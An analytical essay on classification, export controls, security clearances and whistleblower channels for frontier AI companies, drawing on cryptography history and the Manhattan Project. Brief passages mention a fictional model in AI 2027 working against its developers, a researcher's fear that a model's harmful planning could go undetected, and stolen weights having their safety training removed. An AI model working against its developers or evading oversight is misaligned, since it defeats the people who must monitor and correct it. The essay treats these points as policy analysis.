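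The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, had already come into conflict with academic cryptographers. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing or presenting research on cryptography might break the rules on arms exports. The NSA said he had acted on his own, but MIT researchers still delayed sending out their paper on RSA, later one of the world's most widely used encryption systems, while lawyers studied the problem. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work because the university's lawyers thought he could bear the legal risk better than they could.

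In May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel undermined Meyer's argument by concluding that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The NSA turned to persuasion, and in 1981 a committee of academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Davida dissented from the recommendation, but many researchers followed it. The NSA thus obtained through cooperation some of what it could not safely require, much as it seems to have done with AI companies in 2026.

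### How a contract can bring in private work

A government contract can avoid the ownership problem, because work that a company does under it is "produced for" the government. Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, had asked the National Science Foundation for a research grant, and in 1980 he objected when he learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of the work instead. He feared that the agency might then classify his results.

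An agency that buys access to a commercial model does not acquire the method that produced it, and federal purchasing rules generally let companies keep their rights in technology they developed at their own expense. But if the agency pays the company to train the model further on intelligence files, the agency would probably classify the new weights, because they might reveal what the files contained.

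Knowledge that moves between classified and commercial work is harder to handle. An engineer on a classified project may learn that a training method works unusually well, then use it in the company's commercial model. The government could say that the commercial work now incorporates classified information, and the engineer might not be allowed to tell colleagues what the problem is. The company could lose control of that line of research without having agreed to sell it.

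### How export controls took two models off the market

Export controls can cover a private company's technology even without a government contract. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in San Francisco counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rules for commercial technology normally exempt unclassified information that anyone can freely obtain. A company could therefore escape most of the restrictions on a training method by publishing it, whereas publishing classified information would be a crime.

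In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular exporter that it needs a licence for a particular item. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

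Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers to make sure it complied. The rule was about foreigners, but Americans lost access too, presumably because the company could not quickly establish every user's nationality. The government had not published the order when Just Security, a national security law site, analysed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

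An unnamed senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with its latest release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said the company had been unwilling to address the government's concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5. If so, Commerce was using an export licence partly to settle a dispute about product safety.

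In late June, Commerce let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with a list of approved organisations and with its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew all the controls after a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, less than three weeks after the first letter, and no court ruled on whether the controls were lawful.

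The export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 may have been open to challenge. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter imposing them relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 about emerging technologies. That section allows interim controls by letter, but only on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He could be right if an earlier process had already identified the technology, or if the department also relied on another power. But Anthropic would have had difficulty suing, because the act exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review.

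Commerce could use the same kind of letter to stop a company from teaching a training method to foreign engineers, who make up a large part of the AI workforce. Their American colleagues could still use it. The method would not be classified, but the company might have to divide its research teams by nationality.

Lawfare, another national security law site, argued in October that the government had in practice created a licensing system. It noted that OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Early in November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the supposedly voluntary framework. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may find it hard to refuse such a request.

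### What Congress could add

Congress could pass a law for AI modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, making certain training methods secret from the moment they are created, no matter who paid for them. This would be the clearest way to reach the hypothetical company's method, but the secret category would be hard to define. Uranium enrichment is a fairly distinct subject, whereas the mathematics used to train a leading model is also used in medical imaging, weather forecasting and university courses. A law broad enough to cover the next important method would probably also cover a lot of harmless work.

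A less drastic proposal, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and a discussion of whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off-limits. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some of these capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories. A law that did this could restrict what a model may do without classifying how the company trained it, though officials would probably classify at least some of the work they kept for themselves.

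### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published two new cryptographic attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the methods and says that neither attack affected systems in use. Cryptographers normally publish such results because they trust a system only after many people have tried to break it.

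Anthropic and OpenAI treated their later findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had reported these promptly to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the federal government's post-quantum standards, which are newer systems designed to resist quantum computers.

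*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government had been discussing the work with the companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause, partly for fear that China would steal the results. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he doesn't name.

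Reuters' two unnamed sources said all three companies had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google's work had practically stopped in November. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit what customers could do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

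Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive to limit research, while Reuters and VandeHei describe a request. DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) reports that the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause. Sam Altman said in a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". OpenAI may have cooperated willingly, though it also had good reason to stay on good terms with its regulators.

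Nothing made public by 8 December shows that the government has classified the companies' findings. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI present the restrictions as their own decision, made in consultation with officials. One of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers might in future have their work classified and lose access to it. On the facts known so far, the government would find it difficult to classify the companies' findings lawfully under Executive Order 13526, because the companies made the discoveries themselves and consulting an agency doesn't give that agency ownership or control of them.

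The government need not announce classification decisions, so this does not prove that everything is unclassified. The NSA has very likely classified its own analysis of which government systems are exposed. If it shared that analysis with the companies, later research that drew on it could become classified too. A formal agreement giving the NSA control over the findings would also strengthen its case for classifying them.

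A criminal law from 1950 might reach further than the executive order. It punishes the disclosure of classified information about the "code, cipher, or cryptographic system" of the United States or a foreign government. It treats information as classified if an agency has specifically restricted it for national security reasons, and does not mention ownership. The New York Times reported that the concern involved elliptic-curve cryptography, which US agencies use to protect some of their own secrets. Courts have not settled whether the law covers a weakness that a private company finds in this cryptography. Prosecutors could argue that such a weakness is information about a government cipher. Defence lawyers would reply that an agency can't use this law to make a private discovery classified when the executive order gives it no power to do so.

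Meanwhile, the public received confusing information. On 2 December, the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat", while a joint notice from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both can be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how severe the danger was. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had also announced a theoretical attack on some post-quantum encryption, which the companies later said was unrelated.

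### First Amendment objections and the government's replies

The First Amendment protects scientific publication, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of proof. Those documents belonged to the government, so a company that wanted to publish its own mathematics would seem to have an even stronger claim.

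The government's best reply is that some disclosures cause immediate and irreversible harm. Judge Warren accepted that argument for the hydrogen bomb. It might also apply to a working attack on the encryption that protects banks and hospitals, especially if they needed only a few months to switch to something safer. The argument is weaker for a theoretical result that nobody can use yet, and weaker still for a training method whose danger depends on what someone later does with the model.

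A restraint is also hard to justify if it won't prevent the harm. The *Progressive* injunction became pointless when someone else published the information. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, made a similar objection about AI and encryption, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Officials could answer that even a short delay would give organisations time to replace vulnerable systems. That argument would support a temporary limit on particular findings, but not a permanent requirement for NSA approval.

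The government can also argue that it is regulating a tool rather than speech, because model weights perform a function when a computer runs them. Requiring a licence to export weights differs from banning an article about them. American courts have given this distinction some support. In the 1990s and in 2000, judges held that source code can be protected speech, but also recognised that the government may have more room to regulate its practical function. A training method described in English, whether in writing or at a conference, is closer to an article because a computer cannot run the description.

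*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) draws on history to argue against leaving these decisions to the NSA. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted communications while letting the government keep the keys. Matt Blaze, an independent computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned it. The NSA also secretly influenced a federal standard for generating encryption keys, which the standards agency withdrew after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures. An agency that both breaks codes and recommends them has conflicting interests when someone discovers a weakness. If it learns of the weakness first, it could delay a repair to exploit it.

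Restrictions on the models also affect people outside the companies. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) reports that colleagues at universities could no longer get leading models to help with ordinary cryptographic research. Anthropic's new policy forbids customers from using Claude to develop new ways to break widely used cryptography. The company expects this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but concedes that the policy may block some legitimate mathematics. Cryptographers are presumably a very small share of its users, so even that percentage could include much of their work.

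The First Amendment binds only governments, so it would matter here only if officials had coerced Anthropic into the policy. The Supreme Court unanimously held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not threaten private businesses to suppress speech they dislike. The June export order concerned a different dispute, but it could help someone argue that a later request carried an implied threat. The NSA rejects this account. It said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026).

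It may be hard to find anyone who can take the question to court. The companies have the strongest standing to sue, but they say they support cooperation. An academic whose requests Claude now refuses would have to show that the government caused the refusal and that a court order would end it. In another 2024 case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their social media posts failed to show such a link. An employee would also face Anthropic's or OpenAI's own confidentiality agreements, which the companies can enforce whether or not the NSA had any right to ask for silence.

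## How security and dissent would work in a classified AI company

Thousands of American companies already do classified work, so it is fairly clear which rules a frontier AI company would have to follow if officials classified its methods. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out these rules, which cover everything from background checks to document storage. The manual applies only to the classified part of a company's work, so one team could work under government rules while another followed the company's own.

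### Clearances

A manager at an AI company can now add an engineer to a confidential project in an afternoon. On a classified project, the engineer would need a work-related reason to see the information, a signed non-disclosure agreement with the government, and a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. The company would still propose people for the project, but officials would decide which of them to clear.

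Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign ties, drug use and criminal record, and some agencies also require a lie detector test. In 2025 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average. Officials then keep checking for as long as the person holds the clearance, largely through automated searches of records.

AI companies vet their staff too. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times. The company has also told investors that people apply for its jobs under false identities. But private vetting has legal limits. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a California employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must describe the inquiry and let the applicant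 request the report. That information would be useful to a spy. If the government did the vetting, it could keep sensitive findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation.

A company can't get clearances for its whole staff just in case. The manual tells contractors to request as few clearances as the work allows, and forbids them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". If officials classified a project already under way, many of the people who had created it might have to stop work until they were cleared. The government can grant temporary eligibility in the meantime, but only to American citizens.

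Classification would affect foreign nationals most. Contractors must make "every effort" to keep them out of jobs that may involve classified information. In rare cases, the government lets a foreign national with urgently needed skills see specified material, but never Top Secret or intelligence information. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure overstates how many the rule would exclude, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The companies do not publish the share of their researchers who are not citizens.

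Just Security recommends vetting people according to what they can access. Most staff would need only basic checks, while those who could move model weights or switch off safeguards would face close scrutiny of their finances and foreign contacts. Nationality alone would not bar anyone from most of the work. This approach is much closer to how the companies operate today, but it would be possible only if the government did not classify the models themselves.

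No frontier AI company has said how many of its employees hold clearances. OpenAI's job notice for a Personnel Security Specialist describes a team that arranges clearances and briefings for employees on classified government work. OpenAI wants someone who can handle a "high-volume operational queue", which suggests that more than a handful of employees hold clearances. OpenAI said in January 2025 that researchers with clearances would advise US national laboratories on using its models safely, so at least a few people who work on safety have them.

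### Secure rooms and compartments

Staff handle the most sensitive intelligence in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a room or building that the government has approved for the purpose. They leave phones and smartwatches outside and use computers on separate networks. An engineer whose training run failed at midnight couldn't check the logs from home. At other sites with classified material, federal regulations normally require contractors to post notices at the doors warning that guards may inspect people's belongings.

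AI companies have copied some of this. Constantin reports that OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit the building where its Superintelligence Lab works. OpenAI staff described colleagues admitted to the Strawberry project as "read in", a term that also comes from government secrecy. Within a classified programme, officials can create their own compartments, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give a person access to them.

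The important difference is that government officials, rather than company executives, would decide who gets an exception. Sam Altman could presumably open any tent at OpenAI to a safety researcher who needed to see inside, but he couldn't open a government compartment, and officials might not let Altman himself in.

The *Procedures* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a contractor's senior managers and influential directors to either obtain clearances or be formally excluded from the classified work. To exclude a director, the board must declare that the director's position would not let them adversely affect the company's performance of its classified contracts. A director who joined the board to oversee safety but could not get a clearance would therefore have to give up influence over the classified work, which might need that oversight most.

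### The insider-threat programme

A frontier AI company can organise its insider risk team as it likes and need not tell anyone how. A cleared contractor must appoint a senior official, in writing, to run a programme that gathers and reports signs of a possible insider threat. The official needs a clearance and must normally be an American citizen. The contractor must inspect its own security at least once a year, and government inspectors also review it, sometimes without notice. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees most contractors, plans to judge how mature these programmes are in five areas, including the monitoring of users' activity, according to its web page *Insider Threat*.

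For staff, the bigger change is that the company must share information about them with the government. The *Procedures* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a contractor to give federal investigators relevant personnel files, supervisors' notes and security records on request, and to arrange private interviews. *Reporting requirements*, another section of the Code, requires it to report "adverse information" about any cleared employee, even one who has left, as long as the information is more than rumour. Court rulings protect contractors from defamation claims over such reports.

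Cleared employees have to report on themselves as well. A directive from the Security Executive Agent (2017), the official who sets clearance policy, requires them to get approval for private foreign travel and to disclose close relationships with foreigners. People with Top Secret access must also report marriages, live-in partners, foreign bank accounts and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. They must report any journalist who seeks classified information from them, even if they refuse to help. An AI company might forbid employees to talk to reporters, but few private employers would require them to report a foreign flatmate.

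Cleared employees must also report certain behaviour by their cleared colleagues, including heavy drinking, unexplained wealth, apparent mental health problems that might affect their ability to keep secrets, and unwillingness to follow security rules. Disagreeing with a decision isn't on the list. But if a researcher argued that a rule was preventing a proper safety test and was slow to comply with it, a colleague might feel obliged to report her.

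A dissenter could be better off in one respect. Contractors must use a graduated scale of penalties for security violations. If an inquiry finds that classified information may have leaked, the company must give the government specific reasons for its conclusion, say whether the employee acted deliberately or carelessly, and record any punishment. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI gave him only a verbal reason for his dismissal. A government contractor would have had to put its reasons in writing for officials, though not necessarily for him.

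Companies would also lose some freedom to keep security problems private. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the hacker who broke into its staff forum in 2023. A contractor must promptly send the FBI a written report of even possible espionage at its sites, and a defence contractor must immediately tell the Pentagon about a cyber incident on a classified system.

### Review of writing, and prosecution

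People with access to the most sensitive intelligence make a lifelong promise to submit related writing for government review before they publish it. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained any secrets. A Google DeepMind researcher who dislikes the company's six-month embargo can leave for a university and write about newer ideas. A cleared researcher who did the same might have to send drafts to an agency for decades, and would struggle to show readers that the censors had cut too much, because readers could not see the removed passages.

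A classified AI company would differ most from today's companies in the penalty for a leak. After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, they could still give interviews and look for other jobs. If they had passed on classified information about national defence without permission, they could have faced up to ten years in prison on each count under the Espionage Act. Courts have generally not let defendants in leak cases argue that the public needed to know.

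In 2017 Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor in Georgia, mailed a news site an intelligence report about Russian attempts to hack US election systems. Investigators found that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had been in email contact with the site from a work computer. A judge sentenced her to five years and three months. Linwei Ding got a year less one day for stealing more than two thousand pages from Google. The two sentences aren't a controlled comparison, because Winner pleaded guilty, Ding went to trial, and different judges weighed different facts. But they suggest how much more severely the law can treat a leak when the information belongs to the government.

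Careless mistakes with classified material rarely lead to prison. More often, they lead to a warning, extra training or the loss of a clearance. A researcher deciding whether to speak would still have to consider the risk of prison, whereas the worst outcome of sharing an unclassified document with an evaluator is normally losing their job and perhaps being sued.

### Proposals for more government control

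Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, thinks that private companies cannot protect the most advanced AI alone. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, one of OpenAI's complaints was that Aschenbrenner had told a think tank and a friend that artificial general intelligence would probably become a government project. His long essay *Situational Awareness*, published two months after his dismissal, predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He did not think the state had to own the companies, which might work with it much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon. He expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location, and wanted staff to have clearances, work in SCIFs (secure facilities for handling classified information) and accept constant monitoring.

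*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, is a forecast written as a story. In it, China steals a model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. As security clearances become more common, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, as well as people who sympathise with AI safety, whom it fears will become whistleblowers. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, remains. Later, an insider gives The New York Times a memo showing that the newest model may be working against its developers. The story is not evidence of what would happen, but it illustrates a plausible danger of vetting, that officials may treat a willingness to object as a sign of disloyalty.

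RAND's 2024 report on model weights focuses more on how to protect them than on who should run the project. To withstand the most capable states, RAND suggests measures such as a completely isolated network for the weights, and expects companies to need help from national security agencies. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified intelligence about threats with AI companies and to help pay for security that no company could justify commercially. Both ideas would require some security staff to hold clearances, but the government would not have to classify the research.

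Congress has so far favored advising AI companies on security over controlling them. A House bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook". According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, the playbook would identify the security levels that would require the government to help develop or oversee highly advanced AI, and could include a classified annex. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced their own version, which would also direct the NSA to produce security guidance, according to Kelly's office (*Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*).

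In December 2025 Congress enacted a narrower provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The NSA must publish guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states, including the weaknesses those states could exploit and the parts of the supply chain that would help them most. It may work with companies on a voluntary basis. The law does not address the House bill's most consequential question, which was at what point a company would need the government inside its project.

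A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting staff, according to Just Security. Officials had also considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from that month's executive order after companies objected. More recently, the NSA proposed requiring clearances for AI work on cryptography. This would be unusual, because the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

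### Where a cleared employee could take a warning

Suppose that the hypothetical San Francisco researcher, who thinks her company could no longer catch a model planning something harmful, works on a classified version of it. California's SB 53 would let her write to the state's attorney general, but she could commit a federal crime by including classified details that nobody in that office was cleared to read. The same would apply to METR, to a journalist and to most of her colleagues. She would have these options left:

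| Recipient | When she could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A manager at her company | The manager is cleared for the project | May have approved the design |
| The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog | The concern involves the agency's work or contract | The president can remove the inspector general |
| A government security hotline | She has seen a breach of security rules | Not meant for a badly designed model |
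| The congressional intelligence committees | The work is for an intelligence agency | Usually involves telling the agency first |
| Other members of Congress | They and their staff may receive the material | Many staff lack the clearances |

The employee's legal protection would depend on the customer. If the contract were with the Army, a law for defence contractors would protect her if she reported "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general or a member of Congress, even if nobody had broken a rule. This protection is broader than SB 53's, and she could eventually sue. If the customer were the NSA, that law would not apply. A separate law forbids contractors and agencies from punishing similar reports about intelligence work, but it leaves enforcement to the president, so she would probably have no case in court.

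Intelligence employees and contractors can use a 1998 law to report "urgent concerns" to Congress. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The law covers serious abuses, violations and deficiencies in intelligence activities, but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An agency that wanted to use a new model could therefore argue that a researcher's warning about it was only a disagreement over how much risk to accept.

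Even a complaint that meets the test can be delayed before it reaches Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern under the law. Congress received it about six weeks after the officer filed it, and only because the dispute had become public. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020 and removed about 17 other inspectors general in January 2025.

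The researcher could also lose her clearance. Her company would have to cut off her access at once, and if all her work were classified, she could no longer do her job. If she were only fired, she could join a competitor the next week, but a revoked clearance would count against her at any employer that did similar work. Federal law forbids officials to revoke a clearance as retaliation for a protected disclosure. However, reviewers must defer heavily to an agency's view of the threat, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have rarely been willing to second-guess clearance decisions.

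The government can punish critics by taking away their security clearances. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory and then opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the government annulled that decision because the process had been unfair. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected his claims about the 2020 election, and suspended clearances at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. Fewer than ten people there had clearances, so the company could keep operating, but Krebs resigned. An AI company with hundreds of cleared researchers would risk much more by employing a critic.

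### The Manhattan Project as a test

The American project to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War employed about 130,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, insisted that each person know only what their job required. Guards controlled entry to the sites, censors at Los Alamos read the mail, and counterintelligence agents followed some of the scientists. The project is a fair test of whether such controls stop spies and how they affect people who object.

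They failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, become a citizen and joined the British team sent to help the Americans. Groves's staff relied on British assurances about him. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core, so his job required the information most worth stealing. In 1945 he gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was close to a copy, and historians often estimate that espionage saved Soviet scientists a year or two.

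Compartments did little to stop leaks by people cleared to work inside them. Oppenheimer had also persuaded Groves to allow weekly meetings where the Los Alamos scientists discussed each other's problems, because the work would otherwise have gone too slowly. Investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, after American codebreakers read old Soviet telegrams. He confessed in January 1950. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, independently passed on similar secrets, and nobody ever prosecuted him.

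The controls worked better on scientists who wanted to warn the public. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report arguing against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The committee recommended first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island, and predicted an arms race if the United States did not seek international control. Franck had joined the project on the understanding that he could put his views to someone senior, and he took the report to Washington himself. Within days, four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, considered the question and replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. There is no good evidence that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, read the report.

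Leo Szilard, one of the committee's members, then petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed the version dated 17 July. He sent it through official channels, and it took about a week to reach Groves's office, which held it until 1 August. Truman was abroad, and there is no sign that he saw it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. The Army then refused to let Szilard publish it.

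Modern deadlines might not have helped much. The 1998 law gives officials a total of 21 days to pass on an urgent complaint, and the United States bombed Hiroshima 20 days after the date on the petition.

The scientists' views were more varied than the petition suggests. When the laboratory's director polled 150 of them that July, 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. The public knew nothing of this debate. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in late 1944 when it seemed that Germany had no bomb, had to agree not to tell his colleagues why. He could not have resigned publicly, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in 2026.

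Fuchs got his information out by ignoring the rules, but Franck and Szilard obeyed them, so their information stayed secret. The controls may still have worked against other spies, since Germany and Japan apparently learned little and outsiders can't count the people who were deterred. More openness also might not have changed Truman's decision. But most of the people whom secrecy silenced accepted its purpose. Once the government had announced the bomb's existence, the same scientists campaigned in public, and in 1946 they helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control.

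### Where the comparison fails

The Manhattan Project depended heavily on foreigners and recent immigrants. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, was legally an enemy alien for part of the work, and Szilard became a citizen only in 1943. Groves could make exceptions because it was wartime and Britain was an ally. Today's manual would make many such exceptions difficult, and many of the researchers affected come from China, the country officials most want to keep the secrets from. Unlike physicists in 1943, who had nowhere comparable to go, these researchers could go home or to a company elsewhere and take what they know with them.

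The atomic bomb also needed uranium or plutonium, which took enormous factories to produce, so a spy's notes could save a rival time but not replace the factories, whereas stolen model weights are the finished product. A thief with enough chips can run them immediately.

The largest difference is that AI companies sell what they make. The Army had no customers and could hide whole towns, whereas OpenAI needs revenue, investors and a huge number of users. If the government classified a model's weights, the company would struggle to run the model in ordinary commercial data centres and would lose much of the money that pays for its research, unless the state replaced it. Officials could avoid this by classifying only a few methods or the most advanced internal models. The company would then have to stop secrets from passing between its classified and commercial teams, which share code, computers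 and often staff.

Selling a model also gives outsiders evidence of a kind they did not have about the atomic bomb in 1945. Anyone with an account can test a commercial model and publish its failures without an insider's help. Outsiders could not test a model that the company used only in secret, such as one that designs its successors. The public would then depend on cleared employees almost as completely as it once depended on Franck and Szilard.

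## Whether strict secrecy makes AI safer

People who agree that advanced AI could be very dangerous still disagree about secrecy. Some want frontier AI companies to lock down their work before a hostile state steals it, while others worry more about what a locked-down company could hide. One compromise is to guard a few secrets tightly and release nearly everything else, especially what the companies learn about safety.

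### The security argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, one of the best-known cases for strict secrecy, argued that a comfortable lead over China would give American companies time to make their models safe, and that weak security was losing them that lead. The argument depends on three claims: that stolen weights or methods would arm dangerous people, that theft would erase a lead a company could use to work on safety, and that controls on staff prevent theft.

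The claim about dangerous people is convincing for model weights. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a thief could use further training to remove a stolen model's safety measures and then misuse it freely. The thief wouldn't need a government's resources. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights, says 16 chips are enough to run it. The thief's advantage would last until somebody openly released an equally good model, perhaps months later. Most thieves could do less harm with a stolen training method, because using it at full scale takes a large data centre.

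The evidence that companies use a lead over competitors to work on safety is mixed. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, and spent part of that time on safety tests. That July, when no competitor had matched GPT-4, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

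Anthropic used a lead for safety in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. But withholding a model from customers doesn't slow work on the next one. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its development. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) covers an outside analysis from November that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The analysis gives no sign that the company was slowing down, though a few weeks is little time to change course, and it doesn't show how Anthropic divides its effort between capability and safety.

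How much a leak costs safety depends on this division. Suppose a leaked method saves a rival two months, and the company would have spent 10% of any lead on extra safety work:

Safety time lost: 60 days × 10% = 6 days

If the company would have spent half its lead on safety, the leak would take away 30 days of safety work. The argument for security is therefore much stronger for a company that has committed in advance to using its lead this way. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when it is clearly ahead.

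The claim that staff controls prevent theft is true of some thieves. Two-person approval would have hindered Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files alone. A capable state has more options. Gekker and colleagues conclude that the leading companies face threats from nation states that no single company can handle, and RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable ones. Suppose a state has a 10% chance each year of stealing a model through a recruited employee, a 10% chance of doing it by hacking and a 10% chance of doing it through a supplier, all independent:

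Chance of theft: 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 27%

With the employee route cut to 2%: 1 − (0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 21%

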